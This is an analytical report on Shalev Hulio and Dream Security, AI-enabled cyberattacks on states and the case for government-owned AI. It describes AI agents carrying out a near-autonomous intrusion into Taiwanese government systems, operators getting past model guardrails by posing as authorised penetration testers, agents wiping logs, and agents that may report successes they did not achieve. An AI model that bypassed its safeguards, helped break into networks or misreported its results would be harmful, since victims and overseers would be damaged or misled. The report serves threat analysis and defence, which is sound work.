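# Shalev Hulio and Dream Security on AI-enabled cyberattacks against nations

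## Shalev Hulio, Dream and the case for government-owned AI

Shalev Hulio is an Israeli entrepreneur who co-founded NSO Group, the company that developed the Pegasus spyware. He now runs Dream (also known as Dream Security), a Tel Aviv company that sells AI and cyber-defence systems to governments. During 2026 he has argued that AI has put advanced hacking within reach of dozens of states, up from a handful five years ago, and of small criminal groups. He also warns that critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and payments is exposed. He proposes sovereign AI, in which a government controls the models, data and computers of the AI systems it uses. Dream sells this, so his warnings also help promote its products.

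### From Pegasus to Dream

Pegasus lets a government agency watch what happens on a target's phone. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist. The department said it did so because foreign governments had used the company's spyware against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy staff (박, 2026, *훌리오 드림 CEO "이란, 1년 새 사이버 강자로 부상"*). Hulio stepped down as chief executive in August 2022.

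NSO's critics say Pegasus enabled human rights abuses, and Gee (2024) repeats the charge in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, a profile of Hulio's later ventures. Hulio has pointed to the use of Pegasus in tracking Israeli hostages after October 2023. According to Maariv's *כולם חשבו שהוא השתגע*, he told the Financial Times in October 2026 that he does not regret his years at NSO and considers them a "huge advantage".

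Dream gives 2023 as its founding date, which is sensible, though the plan was about a year older. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that Hulio was starting a security firm with Sebastian Kurz, the former Austrian chancellor. Hulio said at the time that they had decided to leave the "offensive side" of the business. Dream launched publicly with a video from the Gaza Strip in November 2023, a month after Hamas's attack on Israel. Sales began in late 2024.

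The third founder is Gil Dolev, the chief technology officer, who had worked at Microsoft and in Israeli defence units. Kurz is president. *From Offensive to Defensive*, a friendly account by the investor Bain Capital Ventures, traces Kurz's interest to a cyberattack during his re-election campaign, when he struggled to get a full picture of the threat across Austria's agencies.

Bain Capital Ventures put the contracts from Dream's first six months of sales at more than $130 million. By June 2026 the total value of signed contracts, as distinct from money received, was close to $300 million, and Dream raised another $260 million from investors at a valuation of $3 billion, roughly three times its valuation in early 2025. Bicycle Capital and Group 11 led the round, which brought the total raised to $412 million, as The Jerusalem Post's *Former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz bets on AI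 governments can control* reported. Globes' *Dream Security raises $260m at $3b valuation* (2026) cites estimates that annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

Dream employs about 350 people in Tel Aviv, Abu Dhabi and Vienna. It says its customers are governments and infrastructure operators in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia but doesn't name them, so outsiders have few people to ask how well the products work. By July 2026 it was also courting Latin American governments aligned with President Trump, according to *Pegasus creator's Dream targets Latin America's new right* (Stan, 2026).

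### What the company sells

Dream's three main products can all run on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to the internet. *Dream raises $260M for its sovereign AI and cybersecurity tools* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a clear outside description of the products.

Atlas is the general-purpose one. A government installs a set of AI models on its own premises, and officials ask questions about their own data through a chat window much like ChatGPT's. Dream suggests uses such as catching fraud and managing public procurement.

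Sphere maps a government's networks and looks for attack paths, the sequences of steps an intruder could take to exploit a weakness. An intruder who gets into one office computer rarely finds what they want there and has to move to other machines on the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement. A map like Sphere's is useful largely because it shows where this could happen. Sphere then adds intelligence about what hackers are doing, so that staff can first fix the flaws hackers are already exploiting.

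Hero consists of several AI agents that look for software flaws not on any list. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and carry out many steps towards a goal. Dream says that Hero can find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An attacker can use a zero-day to get past a defender who has installed every available update, but a defender who finds the flaw can have it fixed.

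### The CyberGym result

Dream's most checkable claim about its technology is that Hero scored 96.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Dream (2026) announced the result on 4 September 2026 and called it "the highest score ever recorded". Hero is built around Hercules, Dream's specialised security model. The score is for the complete system of agents and tools, as Dream points out, so it does not show how Hercules would rank on its own.

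*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source software projects. In the usual test, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 83.1% in April 2026.

An earlier result contradicted Dream's claim to the top CyberGym score. TrendAI had reported 97% eight days before Dream's announcement, according to Gibson's *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026). A week after the announcement, Ant Group took first place with 98.5%, according to TMTPost's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. The latest leader on record is the Chinese security company 360, with 99.4% at the end of October, according to CNFOL's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym*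 (2026).

These gaps are weak evidence that one system is better than another. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post from another security company, argues that some of the remaining failures come from mismatches in the test, and that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. More important, the standard version uses only flaws that people have already found, described and fixed. The test does not measure whether a system can find an unknown flaw or write a repair that works. The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked 'most powerful cyber-defence AI' globally* (2026) therefore made a bigger claim in its headline than the result supports. Hero is plainly one of several strong systems.

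Dream built Hercules from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Dream then trained it further on records of Hero's own research into open-source code, compiled programs and device software. NSFOCUS, a competitor, reported 95.02% on CyberGym with a system built on the newer GLM-5.3, so some of Hercules's strength may well have come from GLM-5.2 itself.

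### The argument for sovereign AI

Hulio set out his remedy on 10 November 2026, at the Cyber Week conference, to reporters invited by the Israeli foreign ministry. He thinks governments should start from smaller models instead of each building their own ChatGPT. These models would have 30, 50 or 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of a model's size). A government would have separate models for fields such as intelligence, health, defence and finance, and would train each further on its own data and servers. According to 박's record of the interview, Hulio said that building a large model from scratch costs $2–3 billion and that the competition moves ahead in the meantime.

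Hulio compares a large language model to a library. He says governments own books that nobody else has, but carry them around because they have no library to keep them in. He thinks a state can keep using other people's models for ordinary work but should put sensitive material only into its own.

Part of the case is about secrecy, and that part is hard to fault. An intelligence service cannot send its files to a foreign cloud service or let an outside company train on them, however good the model is. But secrecy only requires that the model run on the government's own machines, which any competent team could arrange with a free open-weight model.

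The other part concerns supply, and events strengthened Hulio's case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The models were Mythos and Fable, and Globes described the order as blocking access for non-US citizens. A foreign ministry that relied on either model would have lost it for nineteen days because of a decision it had no say in.

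Hulio responded on LinkedIn, apparently the next day, with a post that opens "What happened with Anthropic yesterday". Dream's home page, *Sovereign AI and National Cyber-Defense Platform for Nation States*, links to the post under the words "A New Reality". Dream announced its $260 million round six days after the order, and its leaders called the American decision a signal that states should build their own AI, according to InternetUA's *Ізраїльський ШІ-стартап Dream залучив $260 млн* (2026). In the Financial Times interview in October, Hulio warned governments about depending on the American technology giants. The headline of Collins (2026), *‘You want to control your own AI’*, comes from the same campaign.

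The June order is Hulio's best example because it shows that Washington can and will cut off foreign users of a model, which a sceptic could previously have called far-fetched. But it is not evidence that the cut-off seriously harmed any government.

Hulio's view of export policy is harder to reconcile with his case for government-owned AI. He opposes restricting model sales in advance because, he argues, a country that cannot buy American models will use Chinese ones. He thinks the United States should keep the strongest models, decide who gets them, and cut off anyone who misuses them. But that power to cut off a customer at any time is why it is risky for a foreign state to rely on an American model. He could reply that a state therefore needs its own model for secret work and can rent models for everything else. That position is consistent, but it also means the policy he recommends to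 Washington would sustain demand for Dream.

### Objections

A government that buys from Dream still depends on a foreign supplier, although Dream tells prospective customers that "technological dependence is a vulnerability" and its website promises "zero foreign reliance". For a customer in Southeast Asia, a system that included Hercules would combine an Israeli company's software with weights originally from a Chinese company. It would very likely run on American chips, since Dream ran its own CyberGym test on Nvidia hardware.

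Hulio told Globes that governments train and run the models in their own data centres and that Dream has no access to their information. If an independent audit confirmed this, the arrangement would protect governments against the supplier reading their data and against someone abroad switching the system off. It would not help with repairs, updates and retraining, which matter a great deal in a field where the best CyberGym score rose from 83.1% to 99.4% in about six months. A government left with last year's defensive model would still own it, but the model would become less useful each month. Washington can also act against an Israeli supplier, as it did when it blacklisted NSO.

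Dream built Hercules by retraining GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, yet Hulio says that Western governments take a large risk if they use Chinese models without deep vetting. He also says that these models have weaker guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests), and that this is one reason attackers, including Iran's, favour them. Dream may have vetted GLM-5.2 thoroughly. But its announcement described the retraining without mentioning any search of the original weights for hidden behaviour, and a careful buyer would ask about that first.

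Dream's models have between 8 and 80 billion parameters, according to Globes, which calls that medium-sized beside Anthropic's. The evidence on whether such models are good enough is mixed. Alibaba's security model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 88.9% on CyberGym in September, according to Sina's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026). Mythos had scored lower in April. So a small model with the right training can match a much larger one from months earlier at one narrow skill. Dream's announcement did not give the size of Hercules, so it can't serve as evidence either way. Ant Group's record came from a system that combined its own model with general-purpose ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A medium-sized model is probably enough to search procurement records for fraud. Being some months behind could matter much more against an attacker who uses the strongest model available to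 hunt for zero-days.

### What the commercial interest changes

When a reporter asked whether countries need their own AI capability, Hulio agreed entirely and said this was why he had founded Dream.

That gives him a reason to overstate the danger, but it is not evidence that he has done so. People who investigate intrusions for governments may see new kinds of attack first, and Hulio, who spent years selling spyware to states, knows something about how they use it. His commercial interest is a greater concern in how Dream chooses which incidents to publish and how to describe them, because the company gains nothing from reporting a quiet month or a clumsy attacker. Its threat reports, including the one on Taiwan, therefore need confirmation from people who do not sell defences against such attacks.

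Dream's 96.6% score on CyberGym is believable, since several competitors reached similar figures on the same public benchmark. But its claim to a record was wrong on the day Dream made it. With Hulio's other statements, too, it seems wise to give more weight to what others can measure than to adjectives and round numbers.

His warnings could also be right without justifying government-owned AI. If AI helps an attacker break into a water plant through a flaw the operator never patched, the operator needs to patch faster. A state-owned language model is only one way to help with that, and perhaps not the cheapest. Governments would have just as much need to keep secret files away from foreign companies if no attacker had ever used AI.

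## Whether AI gives many more states and criminals advanced attack capability

Hulio described the threat at Cyber Week in November 2026, in a talk and in the press interview where he also argued for government-owned AI. He says Chinese AI models had become cheap and nearly as good as American ones about a year earlier, partly through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. He adds that Chinese models have weaker guardrails, so an attacker who lacks skilled people can get much of that skill from a model that seldom refuses.

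Hulio thinks attackers now need fewer specialists and allies. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is supercharging Iran’s cyber threat, Dream CEO Shalev Hulio warns* quotes him as saying that "basically anyone who has access to Chinese models without guardrails" can carry out sophisticated attacks. He told reporters that Iran used to train and work with Russia and China but can now manage alone. In 박's record of the interview, Hulio says that the countries that were very good at cyberattacks five years ago were roughly China, Russia, Israel, the United States and Britain, and that there are now fifty.

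The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Skilled hackers are scarce and slow to train, which has limited who can attack well. If a cheap model does part of their work, more states and criminals will be able to attack well. How many more depends on how much of the work a freely available model can do.

### What AI changes in an attack

Phishing means tricking someone into opening a file or giving up a password. Doing it well used to take a person who was fluent in the target's language and had time to study the target, but a model can do the research and writing in minutes. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that Google found an Iranian group giving Gemini, Google's AI model, a target's biography and asking for a persona likely to draw a reply. But phishing worked well before AI, so attackers mostly gain volume and better grammar.

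Zero-days matter more, because finding one used to take rare experts a long time. Anthropic said its Mythos model found several thousand in a few weeks of testing, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli National Cyber Directorate Warns of “Vulnerability Storm” Amid Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic at first let only about 40 organisations use the model. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (a working attack on such a flaw) that it believes someone developed with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. The criminal who developed it planned to use it on many victims, but Google may have stopped the campaign before it began. Google also named groups linked to China and North Korea that use AI to look for flaws, but both countries were already threats without AI.

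Lateral movement used to require a person at a keyboard, working out an unfamiliar network one machine at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get by themselves in simulated networks. One test involves 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, the Chinese model from which Dream built Hercules, on average kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. A full-length run cost only about $46, but those 11 steps are about a third of the attack, and the network had no defenders watching.

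Hulio's last example is working backwards from a patch. A skilled reader can tell from a company's fix where the flaw was, which exposes everyone who has not yet installed the fix. He says only state-level attackers used to do this, and he believes Iran is now trying it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from 18 Firefox patches. The model built another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

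Mythos is a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, ran a similar test for the research group Epoch AI with the open-weight GLM-5.3. Working from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A small criminal gang can afford that. This is better evidence for Hulio's argument than any he offered, and it involves the kind of model he worries about.

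### How good and how permissive the Chinese models are

Whether Chinese models were "almost as good" a year ago depends on the skill. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in general ability at about three months in 2025. That lag has hardly changed since. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

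The lag in hacking is longer. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, just before the time when Hulio says the Chinese ones had caught up. By summer 2026 it had shrunk to four to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure for GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so the higher number does not show that the gap has grown again.

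Hulio therefore overstates how close the models were, but this does not weaken his argument much. An attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The lag does give defenders who use the strongest closed models a few months to find and fix flaws in their systems first. AISI calls this preparation time, and it helps only if defenders use it. AISI also warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

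He is right about price. At advertised rates, a long run in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

He is also broadly right about guardrails. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits, and refusals barely hindered AISI. However, not all Chinese developers are indifferent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

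Those two weeks could only help so much, because people who download an open-weight model from any country can strip out its guardrails. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the leading closed models, which is less than three months behind Kimi. Without Chinese models, attackers would lose some months of progress but carry on. Hulio's complaint is really about open-weight models in general, which Dream also benefits from.

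### Five countries or fifty

Hulio did not list the fifty countries or define what qualifies a country as one of them. This matters because official counts were well above five long before he says the spread began. In January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT was released, James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, and two other senior officials told the Senate that more than 30 states were developing offensive cyber capabilities.

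If every country with a programme of that sort counts, fifty is believable today, but the 2021 figure cannot have been five. Growth from thirty-odd countries to fifty over a decade would also be unremarkable, and AI would explain only the most recent part of that growth.

Hulio's original five suggest a much stricter standard, under which a state must be able to find its own zero-days, break into well-defended networks and remain there unnoticed. Even by that standard the list is short, since it omits North Korea and Iran, which Washington had publicly blamed for serious attacks well before 2021. To reach fifty, about forty-five more states would have to qualify, and Iran was the only one he discussed at length.

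A sensible standard between these two is whether a state can break into a poorly protected foreign ministry and steal its files. AI has probably helped many countries meet that standard. But some governments could already buy advanced capability without building it, as NSO's customers did. Hulio's "five to fifty" probably looks so dramatic because he applies a strict standard to the first number and a loose one to the second. The phrase works as a slogan for a real trend, but threat assessments should not use it as a statistic.

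Governments share his view of the trend. In spring 2026 Israel's National Cyber Directorate warned chief executives of a coming "Vulnerability Storm". Its head, Yossi Karadi, wrote that any organisation of any size was now a potential target because "the barrier to launching a sophisticated attack continues to fall", according to Calcalist's *Israel warns CEOs*. The warning followed the appearance of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber. Very few people could use either model at the time, so the warning was more a forecast than a finding about attackers. Ravia and Hammer note that the directorate also expects powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long term.

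In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That is close to Hulio's position, but the agencies, unlike him, are not selling a defence system.

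### Iran

Hulio told reporters that Iran was not a notable cyber power until it began to use AI. He said its hackers now use AI to find zero-days and autonomous AI for lateral movement. As evidence, he said "we are seeing" it. He mentioned attacks on water facilities and universities, but he did not tie a particular attack to a particular use of AI in either published account of his remarks.

Other investigators have found many cases of Iranian groups using AI, mostly for less advanced work. In July 2026, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future published a review that drew on findings from Google, OpenAI, the security company Check Point and others. Iranian groups had used models to research targets, write and debug malware, and compose phishing messages. Investigators found emojis in the internal messages of one group's malware, where human programmers rarely put them. In January,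 another attacker, whose methods resembled those of an Iranian state group, used AI to quickly build a campaign against human rights activists. HarfangLab, which investigated the campaign, judged that the AI could not make up for the attacker's lack of deep technical understanding.

Recorded Future concluded that AI had made Iran's existing methods faster without fundamentally changing its capability. Iran's 2026 campaign still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords, data-wiping software and leaks of stolen files, all of which it used before AI. None of the cases in the review involved a zero-day discovered by AI or an AI agent moving through a network by itself.

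Iran has made further progress since July. In August, US officials warned that hackers were already using AI-generated code to develop ways of disrupting American industrial systems. On 2 December, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers appeared to be building AI into its operations. Recorded Future saw signs that the group had installed software for switching between several AI models, and saw servers probably belonging to the group communicating with others that host Anthropic's Claude. It thinks this group or an affiliate probably carried out the recent attacks on European refrigeration systems, but it could not establish whether AI had played any part in them.

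Hulio attributes Iran's rise to Chinese models that became available about a year ago, but Iran has also been fighting the United States and Israel for much of that year. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI was. "What they have done is they've taken the gloves off," Tufts said. A country at war will attack more often with whatever tools it has, and outside observers can mistake the extra attacks for a sign of better tools.

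Most of the models named in these reports are also American. In October 2024, a year before Hulio's turning point, OpenAI banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers for using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment. Google caught Iranian groups using Gemini. But this record is lopsided, because OpenAI and Google can monitor their own services and publish what they find, while nobody can monitor a Chinese model running on a hacker's own computer. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* finds growing evidence that Iran and its proxies use open-weight models in particular, so Hulio may well be right about which models they prefer.

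So far, only his own word supports his stronger claim that Iran uses AI to find zero-days and to move through networks autonomously. Dream may have seen this on a customer's network. The claim is plausible given the test results above, but a government should ask to see the evidence before planning around it.

### A spying group and a criminal gang

A case in Central Asia is better evidence that attack capability is spreading. CloudSEK, a Singapore security company, found a server that a spying group called Silent Lynx had left open to the internet, with the logs of its AI agent still on it. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that the agent ran on Hermes, an open-source agent framework (software that lets one or more AI agents plan, use tools and share results), and relied mainly on DeepSeek models. The operator gave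 it instructions in Russian, sometimes by phone through the messaging app Telegram, and it helped explore networks, collect data and erase traces.

The hackers were inside the network of Tajikistan's national railway from at least mid-August until early October 2026. They used one railway employee's login to enter the system that Tajik ministries use to exchange official letters, and took more than two thousand documents addressed to or routed through the Ministry of Defence. IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026) adds that the system had weak access controls, so an ordinary account could open documents that had nothing to do with railways.

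A group from a country not usually counted as a cyber power used a cheap Chinese model to help steal a neighbour's defence documents. This is very close to what Hulio describes, and CloudSEK does not benefit from Dream's sales.

But two details count against treating it as a new capability. Silent Lynx had been spying on governments since at least 2022, before such agents existed, so AI helped an established group do more of the same. Attribution is also incomplete. CloudSEK has only medium confidence in the link to Kazakhstan, based partly on connections from a home internet provider there, and no one has shown that the Kazakh government was involved. *Break the silence* (Shen, 2026) had reported a month earlier on Kazakhstan-linked attacks against governments across the former Soviet Union, so CloudSEK is not the only source for the general idea of a spying effort based there.

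The criminal case shows speed more than sophistication. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), which draws on Google's findings, describes an attack by a financially motivated gang in the second quarter of 2026. The gang broke into a cloud computing account, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details in bulk, all in under six hours. It used several AI agents working together and collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. Bulk password theft is not new, but a defender who reviews alerts each morning could have missed the entire operation, and more serious intrusions often start with stolen logins.

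Google's view of attackers as a whole changed quickly during the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described mainly productivity gains from AI. The May edition described "industrial-scale" use. In September, the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, using AI no longer distinguishes advanced attackers from others.

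### What a model does not supply

Even if all of these test results are accurate, fifty countries may not have become cyber powers, because a state also has to choose targets worth attacking, maintain servers that nobody can trace to it, avoid detection and use what it steals. Anthropic similarly says of its own patch experiments that finding targets, delivering the exploit and escaping detection still take time and resources, even though the hardest technical step has become much easier.

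The operator of Silent Lynx, for example, made two mistakes that could expose an agency trying to stay hidden for years. The operator had the agent wipe logs in early October, but then left the whole collection of tools and stolen files where CloudSEK could find it. The operator also logged in once from an ordinary home connection in Kazakhstan, despite mostly using the anonymity network Tor.

But the attackers had stolen Tajikistan's letters before CloudSEK published anything, and getting past the victim's defences had not taken great skill. An attacker needs everything on the sceptic's list to spy on a well-defended country for years, but much less to break into a railway with weak passwords or a ministry whose document system barely checks permissions. AI has probably added the most attackers where defences are poorest, and there it may not matter much to the victim whether the attacker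 is a first-rate intelligence service or a careless one.

Hulio's published remarks suggest he would go further than this. "You can conduct sophisticated cyber operations alone," he told reporters, and he says attackers now use AI at every stage, from the first phishing message onwards. He would presumably expect models to take over the remaining tasks too, and they may, since agents already do some of the work of covering attackers' tracks.

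Choosing what to attack and when to hold back looks harder to automate. Hulio says that China moves quietly because it wants information and does not want anyone to notice, while Iran usually does whatever it can, without a strategic plan. If he is right, Iran could have the same models as China and still pose a very different threat.

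## What Dream's threat reports show about autonomous attacks

In an autonomous attack, AI agents choose and carry out the steps of an intrusion with little or no human direction. Dream's main evidence on such attacks is its report of 12 August 2026, *Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia*. Dream did not name the affected government, but the Financial Times, which it briefed first, identified it as Taiwan's.

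Dream reconstructed the attack from the hackers' own files. Its researchers were tracking hackers online when they found a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026). The attackers had built their system from two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Silent Lynx, the group that spied on Tajikistan, also used Hermes.

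### Four days in July

The files record twelve waves of attack over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes how the agents began by reading the code that a government web portal sends to every visitor's browser. They learned from it how the national single sign-on system worked (single sign-on lets an employee use one login for many services), and they mapped 21 connected systems.

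The agents got in through ordinary mistakes. Developers had left test pages on the live system that gave a logged-in session to anyone who requested one. Some employees' passwords followed a pattern based on their staff numbers, and the agents guessed their way into 85 accounts. Of those accounts, 84 also gave access to other internal systems without a further check. The agents took more than 2,500 personnel records, along with database logins.

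The agents chose their next step in a more unusual way. They gave each weakness a confidence score, which rose with supporting evidence. They also scored whole routes into the network, using the share of steps already confirmed and the estimated chance that something would block the rest. After a failure, they searched vulnerability databases, public code and security articles for techniques that suited the target's software, and tried those in the next wave. They discarded seven false alarms, including an apparent database flaw that was really an email server timing out.

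The agents calculated a 99% chance of getting from a guessed account into the internal systems, and 98.8% of the accounts then worked. All 85 accounts used the same sign-on link, so they were likely to succeed or fail together, and the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 85.

The agents moved on to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream's description of the system as "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning is much less serious than breaking in. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* blurred the difference by reporting that the attack "hit" the nuclear agency and the energy companies.

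The agents used no zero-days. They looked for unknown flaws in two public sample projects for the sign-on system, but nothing they found there produced a working attack on the live systems. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents "invented nothing new" to run the intrusion. The case therefore supports Hulio's claim about lateral movement by AI agents, but not his claim about zero-days.

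### What the files leave open

Cardiet (2026), who works for Vectra AI, another security company, points out in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* that the figures of 85 accounts and 2,500 records come from the attack system's own reports. AI agents sometimes report successes they have not had, so these counts need checking against the victims' records. Dream itself checked one of them, the 84 accounts out of 85.

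According to Cardiet, a Dream spokesperson told the trade publication CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of the entity's systems. This seems to conflict with Dream's post, which described "confirmed, real-world compromises against state infrastructure". The spokesperson may have meant that Dream had seen evidence only from the attackers' side.

Outsiders can't settle this from the files because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, according to Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026). Dream may have had good reason, since the archive held officials' passwords and personal details. But investigators can publish technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses and tools the hackers used, without exposing the victims. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains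 that intrusion reports usually include such traces to help other defenders look for the same attacker.

The evidence for a link to China is mostly linguistic. The operators wrote internal notes in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, while the material about the targets was in Traditional Chinese. Hogue-Spears argues that only the Simplified notes are evidence about the attacker, because Taiwan uses Traditional Chinese. He still thinks the operator probably wrote mainland Chinese and chose targets that would interest Beijing. That seems reasonable, but it does not show that the operator worked for the Chinese government. Dream did not name a group.

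Dream also could not identify the AI model behind the agents, so its best-known case is not evidence for Hulio's argument about Chinese models. TechRadar reported that the attack used "eight open-source AI models", but it appears to have confused models with agents, since eight agents can run on one model. The Hermes and OpenClaw frameworks are open source, but an attacker can connect them to a closed model.

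### Taiwan's account

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs responded on 13 August, the day after Dream published. It said its own monitoring units had detected the attacks in July and that its cybersecurity institute had issued warnings from 20 July. The ministry said the attacks came from overseas but did not mention China. It added that the affected agencies had finished dealing with the attacks.

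It also described the attack differently from Dream. Reuters reported that the hackers combined manual operations with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) adds that, according to the ministry, agents can use backup and testing systems as stepping stones, which makes attacks faster and cheaper.

The statement is good confirmation that the attack happened and that AI agents took part, because the ministry had its own evidence and named one of the same frameworks. It does not confirm Dream's figures or show how independently the agents worked.

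Dream and the ministry may disagree partly because they looked at different evidence. The archive contains only what the agents recorded, so a person who typed commands on another computer might leave no trace in it. The ministry could see everything that reached its networks, but network logs rarely show whether a person or a program chose each step. So it makes sense to trust the ministry's claim that people did some of the hacking, and Dream's account of how the agents planned their part.

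### How autonomous was it?

In August, Dream called the Taiwan attack "near-autonomous", and much of the coverage dropped the "near". Dream's October report links back to the case as a "fully autonomous nation-state attack". By then, Taiwan had described manual work in the attack, and nobody had shown that a state was responsible.

Before the agents started, people built the system and got past the models' guardrails by presenting the attack as authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to try to break in. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that humans also appeared to have chosen the initial targets and objectives. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* quotes an unnamed researcher as saying that a human was still involved somewhere. Dream wrote that a system like this needs "careful adjustment to the specific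 task".

So the agents were independent mainly in choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal someone else had set. That is still a big change from using a chatbot to write phishing emails, because an operator no longer has to read each result and type the next command.

Hackers had done something similar the year before. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. According to Firstpost, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each hacking attempt. An outside expert quoted in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) thought key parts of the operation still depended on human direction.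 China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence".

SecureWorld's and CyberScoop's accounts of the Taiwan attack give no comparable count of human decisions, so it is impossible to tell whether the attack was more autonomous than the one Anthropic found, or by how much.

Taiwan was also not the first government that hackers attacked with an AI agent's help. Trend Micro found that one group compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with an agent helping from the initial break-in through lateral movement. Dream's claim to a first therefore depends on a narrow definition, something like the first publicly known attack on a government in which agents chose most of the steps themselves. Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government, according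 to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, more cautiously called it "one of the first documented cases".

The clearest example of autonomy in 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Cardiet notes that no human directed the individual steps, and that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test, so the case shows what agents can do, but not that criminals have equally capable ones.

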